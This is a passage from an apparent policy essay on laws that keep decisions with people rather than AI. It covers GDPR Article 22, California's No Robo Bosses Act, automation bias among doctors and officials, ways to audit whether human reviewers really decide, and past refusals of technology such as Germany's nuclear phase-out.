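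Jedlička also draws on reactance, a psychological theory that people who feel they are losing a freedom become motivated to get it back. A warehouse worker who never cared much about choosing his breaks may start to care when a program chooses them for him. But Jedlička thinks other people will grow attached to AI companions and carers and want more of them. Reactance therefore supports the prediction that societies will divide over AI, which is weaker than predicting that they will resist it.

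The last of Jedlička's main mechanisms is divergence between political systems. The European Union traditionally regulates markets and protects workers, China's Communist Party controls how companies use AI, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts that all of them will hand over decisions at the same pace, as a global loss of human influence would seem to require. These differences are a good reason to expect countries to move at different speeds, but a weaker reason to expect different outcomes, because slower countries may later give way to pressure from faster ones.

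Resistance is therefore likely, but it may not succeed. Jedlička concedes that a government may suppress an upheaval and come out stronger, which could delay change for decades or prevent it permanently. AI could make suppression easier, because strikers and disobedient police have power only while employers and governments need them. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues assume security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution, and he objects that they barely discuss the conflict itself.

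That reply is strongest late in the process, after people have lost their bargaining power. At present, employers still need workers and governments still need votes. Jedlička's own account of how early choices become hard to change suggests why the timing matters. In 1846, for example, the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, and that choice shaped the industry from then on. A rule that workers win while employers need them might similarly outlast their bargaining power, as long as someone kept enforcing it.

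### The European right to refuse an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". The right applies when the decision has legal consequences for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This would cover refusing someone a loan or housing benefit, but not recommending a film.

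An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to in order to enter into or carry out a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The exception for decisions authorised by law gives governments a good deal of room. Any EU country could pass a law that let software decide housing benefit. German administrative law, for example, permits fully automated decisions where a specific law allows them and an official would have had no discretion.

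The word "solely" is a bigger limit. Article 22 doesn't apply if an official makes the decision with the help of software, so an organisation has an incentive to put a person at the end of an automated process and call the decision human.

The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a large credit-rating agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The judges held that automatically calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise the woman would have been left without protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency could deny having decided anything. The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which an organisation can breach even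 if nobody complains.

This ruling could matter to the woman who has lost her job if the benefit office buys fraud scores from a contractor and its officials refuse nearly everyone with a high score. An official signs each refusal, but the contractor's score might still count as an automated decision. The judges did not say how heavily someone must rely on a score before it counts, and the exceptions to Article 22 still apply.

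### Bans and duties of oversight in the EU AI Act

In its AI Act of 2024, the EU fully refused some uses of AI by banning them for everyone. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based purely on their profile or personality, and employers and schools may not use it to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans social scoring when people are treated unjustifiably badly because of how a system rates their general behaviour.

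These bans cover a small part of what AI could decide. Legislators classed hiring, lending, public benefits and several other areas as high-risk and regulated AI there instead of banning it. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

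The AI Act's oversight duties allow software to make decisions. A benefit office could let it settle claims as long as trained officials monitored it and could step in, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply. The Act comes closer to requiring a human decision for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

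### Decisions that American states reserve for people

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so states have made their own rules for particular decisions. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, on 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to rely only on AI when they fire or discipline a worker. He also signed a law that day that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

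California's No Robo Bosses Act takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that an employer that relies primarily on an automated system will need a person to corroborate the result from the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer can't use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system, and name someone who can answer questions. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that examines timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds in the file that she was on protected leave, the reviewer must reject the software's finding.

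The law's effect depends largely on how courts read "solely" and "primarily". An employer that says software was one influence among several may escape the duty to corroborate, and workers will find it hard to prove otherwise. The law also covers only firing and discipline, so a Californian company can let software reject every job applicant without breaching it, even though fewer than one in ten Americans told Rutgers researchers that AI should have the final say on hiring.

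This narrowness probably helped the bill become law. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill of the same name by the same senator, Jerry McNerney. That version covered almost every employment decision, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. It also required employers to give people advance notice of most uses of an automated system. Newsom shared McNerney's worry about harm to workers but called the restrictions overly broad, as Elletson reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025). He objected that businesses would have to send notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and that the bill could stop them from rewarding employees whom customers rated highly.

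McNerney's next bill left out hiring, contractors and advance notices. It passed the Assembly by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027’s potential new employment laws are sitting on Governor Newsom’s desk* (2026). The two bills are useful to compare because they had the same author, governor and central aim, but the comparison doesn't prove that scope alone made the difference. Newsom had also wanted to see first how new state privacy regulations on automated decisions would work.

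The bill also benefited because McNerney could point to workers who had lost their jobs because of a software error, a wrong that anyone can understand without a theory of AI. He also had the support of the California Federation of Labor Unions, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. The federation has members, money and lobbying experience, which people who merely dislike AI usually lack. The state's labour commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors can all enforce the law, so workers won't have to do it alone.

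Some health insurance laws also limit the refusal of AI to decisions that go against the patient. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified professional to deny, delay or change a patient's treatment on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Arizona, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. An insurer may still let software approve a claim.

A benefit office could work in the same way. Software would pay straightforward claims on the day they arrived, and only an official could refuse a claim. This would keep much of automation's speed while giving a human decision to everyone who stood to lose money. But the office would have a new reason to design software that approved too many claims, if it cared more about the cost of officials, or too few, if it cared more about the cost of benefits. The government would also be delegating real power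 over part of its budget, because software would choose whom to pay.

### What voters did in November 2026

Voters in the American elections of November 2026 do not appear to have decided any measure about which decisions AI may make. According to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, AI came closest to the ballot in local votes on data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) describes an initiative on safety standards for companion chatbots that OpenAI tried to put to Californians. The initiative would not have reserved any decision for a person.

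WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* counts 47 data centre measures across the country. Of these, 44 had gone against data centres and one in favour, and two were still undecided. The one result in favour was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

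WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that people in Ohio, which held the most votes, were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water. Someone with those worries could vote against a data centre and still be content for software to decide his mortgage application, so these results should not be read as a vote against AI decisions. Campaigners also tend to seek votes where they expect to win, so the results overstate how well they would do in a national referendum.

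The votes are better evidence of how ordinary people can make a rule. A statewide coalition that included lawyers helped more than a dozen Ohio communities word their measures, so residents didn't need to invent a legal argument in each town. Nine communities approved versions of one model text. In Piqua, voters banned data centres and also removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta. The coalition now hopes to put a ban on large data centres into the state constitution.

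Kansas voters passed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Later politicians will therefore find the ban hard to undo. In Ohio, most projects that already have permits will go ahead despite the state's new rules.

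AI decisions are harder to campaign against than data centres. A data centre has an address, neighbours and a planning application that a council must approve in public. A benefit office can install new software without anyone outside noticing, and an organiser would have to find the claimants it refuses, who live all over the country and don't know one another.

Arizona held the nearest thing to a vote on automated decisions. KNAU's *Arizona voters approved most GOP-backed ballot measures* (2026) reports that voters passed Proposition 319, which bars towns from starting to use cameras to enforce speed limits and red lights. Towns that already have cameras must ask their voters before renewing a contract. The result may reflect dislike of speeding fines more than any view about machines. Still, it shows that a state can refuse an automated system that has been in use for years, even if it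 lets existing systems run until their contracts end.

Politicians must also judge how much the subject matters to voters. In an NBC exit poll that Engadget cites, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the Cato Institute cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 per cent called the subject their most important issue. Both figures can be right, because a voter can care about many issues and still choose a candidate mainly because of the cost of living. The second figure means that a legislator will lose few votes over a weak rule on AI decisions, while the companies that the rule affects will pay attention to every clause.

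### How governments loosened their rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with a more permissive rule. Organisations may now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect a person, if they inform her, let her respond, and let her contest the decision and have a human intervene. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, are still generally restricted. The Act is stricter in one respect, because a decision counts as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in it.

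The change shifts the burden of acting from the office to the woman claiming housing benefit. Under the old rule, the office normally needed an official to make the decision or a specific legal reason to do without one. Under the new rule, software may refuse her claim, and she must then learn that she can object, write the objection and wait without the money. Many people in her position will not object, including some with valid claims.

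In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar change to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. According to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions (*GDPR position Omnibus*, 2026). A company could also use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Campaigners fought the proposal, and Liberties' *Tech & Rights* links it to the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

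Their campaign seemed to have worked by the spring of 2026. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft by the member states left Article 22 unchanged. That draft also dropped a plan to narrow the definition of personal data, but the position the member states agreed in October included a narrower definition, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The spring draft is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to Article 22. At the end of October the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, and the final wording will depend on negotiations after that, so the existing article remains law for now.

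The EU has already postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to *Изкуствен интелект*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The duties will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Officially, the delay gives time to prepare technical standards. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish MEP who helped steer the law through Parliament, described it as pressing the pause button so that technology companies would grow in Europe and stay there.

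In the same vote, Parliament banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or depict the sexual abuse of children. Hardly any business wanted to defend those systems, whereas thousands will have to supervise high-risk AI. This suggests that an outright ban on something few respectable firms do can be politically easier than a duty of oversight. Banning AI from hiring and lending is much harder, because ordinary firms do both every day.

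Colorado rewrote its AI Act of 2024 before it took effect. The act would have imposed duties on companies that use AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the federal Justice Department challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy organisation, criticised the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Polis already had doubts about the original act when he signed it.

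Both Colorado's act and the European duties were vulnerable partly because they had not yet come into force. Companies could already estimate what compliance would cost them, but no applicant had yet used the rules to overturn a decision, so nobody could point to a protection they were about to lose. Britain changed Article 22 after it had been in force for years, so time in force doesn't make a rule safe, though it may make it easier for defenders to explain what the rule does.

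President Trump's administration has meanwhile tried to override state AI laws in general. The Senate rejected one such attempt by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, sought comments on a statement that federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to displace state law. By the end of November 2026 none of these efforts had produced a statute.

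The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 recommends that states not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). This principle puts human-only rules at risk because they stop AI from doing what a person may lawfully do, such as a manager dismissing an employee or a doctor turning down a treatment. If Congress adopted the principle, whether each such rule survived would depend on how judges interpreted "unduly".

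The leading bills in Congress would restrict these rules much less. A draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but left them free to regulate its use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act would also leave in place state rules for organisations that use AI. California's law on dismissals would probably survive either bill, because it binds employers, not developers. Industry representatives still want one national standard, and argue that differing state rules fall hardest on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects even to a temporary freeze because three years is "a lifetime in AI", as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States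 Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

The elections have improved the states' position. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But the Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. If neither side can pass its version, state laws will stay in force while the administration continues to challenge them in court.

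## How to tell whether a person still decides

Most laws that restrict AI decisions require a person to take part, but an official who signs whatever the software drafts hasn't really decided anything. Such a nominal human decision looks just like a real one on paper.

Lawmakers have been slow to define when a person still decides. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, and 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion. The other seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined the term precisely. An auditor therefore has to work out whether the official who signed a decision would have corrected it if it had been wrong.

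### How reviewing turns into signing

Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a day. Software drafts each decision, and the law requires an official to approve it. To review a claim properly, the official must read the application, compare it with the lease and the bank statements, and work out whether the draft is right. This takes 12 minutes. An official who works 360 minutes a day can review 30 claims, so the agency needs 334 reviewers.

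The office employs 20 officials, and each has to approve 500 claims a day, which leaves about 43 seconds per claim. That is enough time to check that the name on the letter matches the name on the file, but not to read a lease. An official who spends the full 12 minutes on one doubtful claim uses up the time meant for nearly 17.

The agency could get into this position without anyone wanting to evade the law. It might start with 334 reviewers who rarely change a draft because the software is usually right. A manager looking for savings then sees hundreds of people who seem to do nothing, and their jobs become harder to defend as the software improves.

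In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that reviewers need the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest a system's output. Even small procedural rules can give reviewers an incentive to agree. Britain's Home Office, for example, uses a system called IPIC to recommend what officials should do next in immigration cases. According to the immigration law site EIN, officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but don't have to explain why they accept one. The campaign group Privacy International adds that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, and asks what would stop staff with targets and backlogs from simply agreeing.

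In a reply published by the ICO, the data protection regulator, the Home Office says that a member of staff considers every recommendation and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Both accounts may be true, since officials without targets may still prefer to accept a recommendation if rejecting it takes longer and more cases are waiting. Lawyers for people in immigration detention told Privacy International that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording reasons. None of this shows how often officials accept wrong recommendations.

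Officials also have to think about blame. An expert who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong has to defend his choice, so agreeing can look safer, as the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Agreeing is usually safe even when the system is wrong, because the mistake may never come to light. If it does, managers may still blame the person who signed off. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

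### What professionals do with wrong advice

Even people with enough time and no reason to fear blame tend to follow a machine's recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers call this automation bias and can measure it by giving professionals bad advice on purpose.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for an experiment with doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

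Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three must have been about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether these doctors would have done better alone. But the planted errors lowered doctors' scores despite their training and their freedom to ignore the advice.

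*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a larger experiment that did include a comparison with unaided work. In this simulated study of 223 health professionals, people were much less accurate with incorrect AI advice than with no advice. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to check. This is a problem for the benefits agency, because the complicated claims are the ones that most need a person.

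However, people who defer to AI still use some judgment. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first on their own. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and gave up 23 correct answers.

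When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65 per cent of the time. Doctors did so in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The samples are small, and the researchers didn't control which wrong answers looked well supported, so those questions may have been harder. Still, the result suggests that officials would be most likely to approve a wrong refusal if the software cited a real regulation alongside it.

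*AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations didn't remove the effect. The study tested whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes, as lawmakers often hope they will.

Green found similar problems in older research on police and courts. London officers who checked live facial recognition matches believed them about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges, by contrast, often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green concludes that people are bad at knowing when to overrule a machine, though he cites one exception, child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who caught many of an algorithm's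 errors. His evidence predates today's chatbots. The medical trials also found that wrong advice easily misleads people, but the dermatologists were better at telling good advice from bad than his conclusion suggests.

Information about an AI's reliability may make reviewers more careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI, again with errors planted in three of six recommendations. Some of the doctors also saw the chatbot's usual accuracy and a traffic light based on three other AI models' ratings of each recommendation's reliability. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors without these aids. However, the traffic light also depended on AI, so it could still be green for a wrong recommendation if all the models made the same mistake.

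### Whether people lose the skill to disagree

Reviewers who stop working out answers themselves may eventually lose the ability to. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out such growths. The clinics used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after its introduction. Without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations in the three months after.

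This may not be a loss of skill. The patients in the two periods differed, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers adjusted for some differences but didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. An agency that wants to take decisions back from AI would probably find it easier to restore a habit than a skill.

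A Norwegian trial was better designed to answer the question. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before.

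The Norwegian trial makes a large, rapid loss of skill less likely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. For the less experienced group, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of finding a growth to a rise of about a third. There is also some evidence that AI can teach. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later examinations, but the study covered only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of skill loss apart from the Polish study.

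Officials at the benefits agency could lose more skill than any of these doctors. A doctor with AI still steers the camera and looks at the whole bowel, so every examination is practice. An official who has 43 seconds for each claim never works one out, and a recruit who joins after the software arrives may never learn how. No one seems to have measured how several years of such work would affect officials' skills.

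### Tests an auditor could run

An auditor first needs records. The digital rights group EFF found that Draft One, Axon's program for drafting police reports, kept no record of which parts the AI wrote and which the officer added, so nobody could later check whether officers had corrected anything. A benefits agency, for example, should keep every draft, the final decision, and a log of which documents the official opened and for how long.

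These logs record the time spent on each case, which is the easiest test to apply. At the agency it is almost enough by itself, because no official can review a claim in 43 seconds if the work takes 12 minutes. In less extreme cases, time can mislead, because an official may leave a file open during lunch or need only two minutes to settle a simple claim properly. Averages also don't show how officials divide their day. If an official spent half his day reviewing 15 claims properly, the other 485 would get about 22 seconds each. More useful tests are whether officials spend longer on difficult claims and whether they open the evidence.

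The rate of overruling is also easy to calculate but easy to misread, because a low rate may mean a good system or an idle reviewer. Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as fully automated if people agree with the machine too often, which gives reviewers a reason to disagree for the sake of appearances. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 claims to show why the rate is such weak evidence.

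| Wrong drafts | What reviewers do | Drafts overruled | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Review carefully | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| 100 | Reject a few at random | 90 | About 1 | About 89 |
| 100 | Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Review carefully | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The share of AI drafts that reviewers overrule doesn't by itself show whether they are exercising judgment. Careful reviewers can overrule as many drafts as reviewers who choose at random, and when the system is very good, careful reviewers overrule almost as few as people who approve everything. To interpret the rate, someone has to recheck a sample of claims, including ones that nobody overruled, and find out which drafts were wrong.

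An auditor who plants errors can avoid some of this work, because he already knows which drafts are wrong. In *Reporting Live*, an article in a police trade magazine, Axon describes its version of this, a setting that adds obvious errors to a draft report and requires the officer to remove them before submitting it. According to the ACLU (2024), one such error might be a flying squirrel entering the scene, and Axon's chief executive admitted that police departments had given the feature "not-great feedback".

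An official who removes a planted flying squirrel has shown only that they skimmed the text, and could still miss a wrongly calculated rent. The planted errors should therefore resemble the mistakes the software really makes, as they did in the trials with doctors. The agency would also have to intercept any missed errors before they harmed a claimant. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate would probably lie between 50 and 70 per cent. That is precise enough to judge the agency, but five errors for each of the 20 reviewers would be too few to judge any one of them. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted errors, or become more alert for a few weeks after hearing about the test. Even so, of all the tests, this one comes closest to measuring directly whether a person would have changed a wrong decision.

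Planted errors can reveal only the kinds of mistake the auditor thought of. To find others, the auditor can have officials decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's answer. At 12 minutes each, 300 claims would take one official ten working days. If these officials disagreed with the AI on 24 claims, but the officials who signed the original decisions had overruled it on only three, the signing officials were probably accepting answers they wouldn't have reached themselves.

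The officials who accepted the AI's drafts may have been right to, since those working without it could have been mistaken. People also disagree with one another, so the auditor should give each claim to two officials who work separately. Their disagreeing with the AI on 24 claims means little if they also disagree with each other on 24. Close agreement between the two officials can also mislead if both learned the job by reading the AI's drafts.

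The agency could also make its reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the draft, as Chanda and colleagues did with the dermatologists. Green considers this a promising way to improve people's judgment, and it would let the auditor measure how often reviewers accept good advice and resist bad advice. But it would take nearly the full 12 minutes per claim, so an agency with 20 reviewers couldn't do it for every claim.

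A period without the system tests whether the agency could go back to making decisions itself. If the agency switched off the software for everyone, its 20 reviewers could decide 600 claims a day, leaving 9,400 unanswered. After five days, 47,000 people would be waiting. The agency would fail the test even if every reviewer was excellent, and it would benefit from knowing this before a cyberattack or a court order shuts the software off. To test skill separately, it could take two reviewers at a time off the software for a month and compare their accuracy with their accuracy before the agency adopted it.

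Such a trial can make people look better than they are, because they try harder when they know someone is watching or because a manager quietly gives them easy claims. It can also make them look worse if they are only out of practice and would recover within weeks. Many agencies will have no record of how well their staff worked before automation. They could instead compare their staff with those at an office that never adopted the software, provided it handles similar claims.

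### Whether nominal oversight is better than none

Green argues that people can't provide the protection that rules requiring human oversight are meant to ensure, so the rules mainly make flawed systems look acceptable. He uses a Wisconsin case in which the state's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use scores unless they may change a sentence, and if they may, the court needed to ask whether they were good enough.

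An official's signature preserves accountability, as defenders of oversight rules can argue, when the official had a real chance to decide otherwise. The woman whose housing benefit the agency refuses can ask him for his reasons, and a court can question him. But when he had 43 seconds, he takes the blame for a decision he could hardly have changed, while the managers who hired 20 reviewers instead of 334 escape it. Green thinks this suits agencies and suppliers, who can praise the algorithm when it does well and blame the operator when it doesn't. An oversight rule therefore preserves accountability only if it also makes managers answer for the caseload.

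The other reply is that keeping people involved makes it possible to take decision-making back from AI, which matters a great deal to the arguments about gradual disempowerment. An agency with 334 practised reviewers could stop using its software tomorrow, but with 20 it could decide only 6 per cent of its claims, regardless of who was legally in charge. Real review depends on the same staff, so a rule that keeps people involved only in name largely fails to secure either review or reversal.

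A weak oversight rule still does some good. While the law says that an official decides, a government can restore real review by hiring and training people, without a vote in parliament. Judges can also examine how a decision was actually made, not just who signed it, as the EU's Court of Justice did with the lender's decision in the SCHUFA case. If the law allowed software to decide, a claimant could not argue that the lack of a real human decision was itself unlawful. These are good reasons to tighten the rule instead of repealing it, though they don't help a claimant whose file nobody reads today.

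Green would still allow government algorithms and human oversight, but before an agency used an algorithm in important decisions, it would have to publish its reasons and evidence that its form of oversight works, and then win public approval. The agency with 20 reviewers would fail at once. Reviewers may grow careless and managers may cut staff after launch, so an agency would also have to repeat the tests for as long as it used the algorithm.

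If the agency can't afford 334 reviewers, it could have its 20 review 600 claims a day properly, perhaps those where a mistake would do the most harm, and tell the other 9,400 claimants that software alone had decided their claims. Those claimants would then know they had good reason to appeal. An agency in the EU would probably resist this, because Article 22 could make many of those decisions unlawful once the agency admitted that nobody had reviewed them.

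## What earlier refusals of technology achieved and cost

Keeping 334 officials to review benefit claims would mean paying their salaries every year, even once software could do most of the work for less. Societies have sometimes accepted costs like this. Germany closed nuclear reactors that produced cheap electricity, and most European countries have kept genetically modified crops out of their fields for more than 25 years. But in many other supposed refusals, the technology worked too poorly or cost too much for anyone to miss it.

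### Two collections of refused technologies

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas introduced a collection of about 160 possible cases of technological restraint, to test the belief that nobody can hold back a technology that promises money or military power. He says many of them need much more analysis. Governments, for example, started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. English builders did without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Some of the cases are delays that nobody chose. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle was introduced in 1733, apparently because no one had thought of it, so that case is not evidence about refusal.

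The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, uses a stricter rule. It counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. For example, it would count an airline that rejected a profitable faster aircraft to spare people on the ground from the noise, but not one that rejected a faster aircraft because it would lose money.

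AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for three cases the group has investigated. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Nuclear power could be worth $1 billion to $10 billion and save 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year in countries that have held it back. Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers could have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

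AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* identifies the biggest weakness in these figures: it's unclear who could have collected the money. A refusal is impressive only if someone could have profited and still held back. If a drug company had finished its COVID-19 vaccine two months earlier, for example, most of the benefit would have gone to people who stayed alive, and little to the company.

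Neither collection counts the times when people adopted a technology despite their worries, so we can't use them to work out how often refusals succeed. Even a long list probably also misses many successful refusals because, as Maas points out, people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget the ones that nobody built.

### Nuclear power in Germany

Germany's refusal of nuclear power grew out of a protest movement that began in the 1970s. According to RenewEconomy's *Why Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power is smart economics*, the movement gave rise to the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1983 and joined a national government in 1998. That government banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government later decided to keep the newest reactors running into the 2030s. It reversed this decision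 within three months of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, after an estimated 250,000 Germans had protested in the streets. Eight of the 17 reactors closed that year, and the last ones in April 2023.

The government could easily enforce the closures, since four large companies owned the plants and nobody can run a reactor in secret. The companies opposed the policy, but they also owned coal and gas plants that earned more once the reactors had shut. A tax on nuclear fuel would also have taken much of the profit from running the reactors longer.

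Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what the first ten closures cost between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine learning model on hourly records of power-plant output, demand, weather and prices. The model then predicted how much each plant would have generated with the reactors open and with them closed. Coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity, and gas plants and imports supplied the rest. The researchers put a price on each difference between the two predictions:

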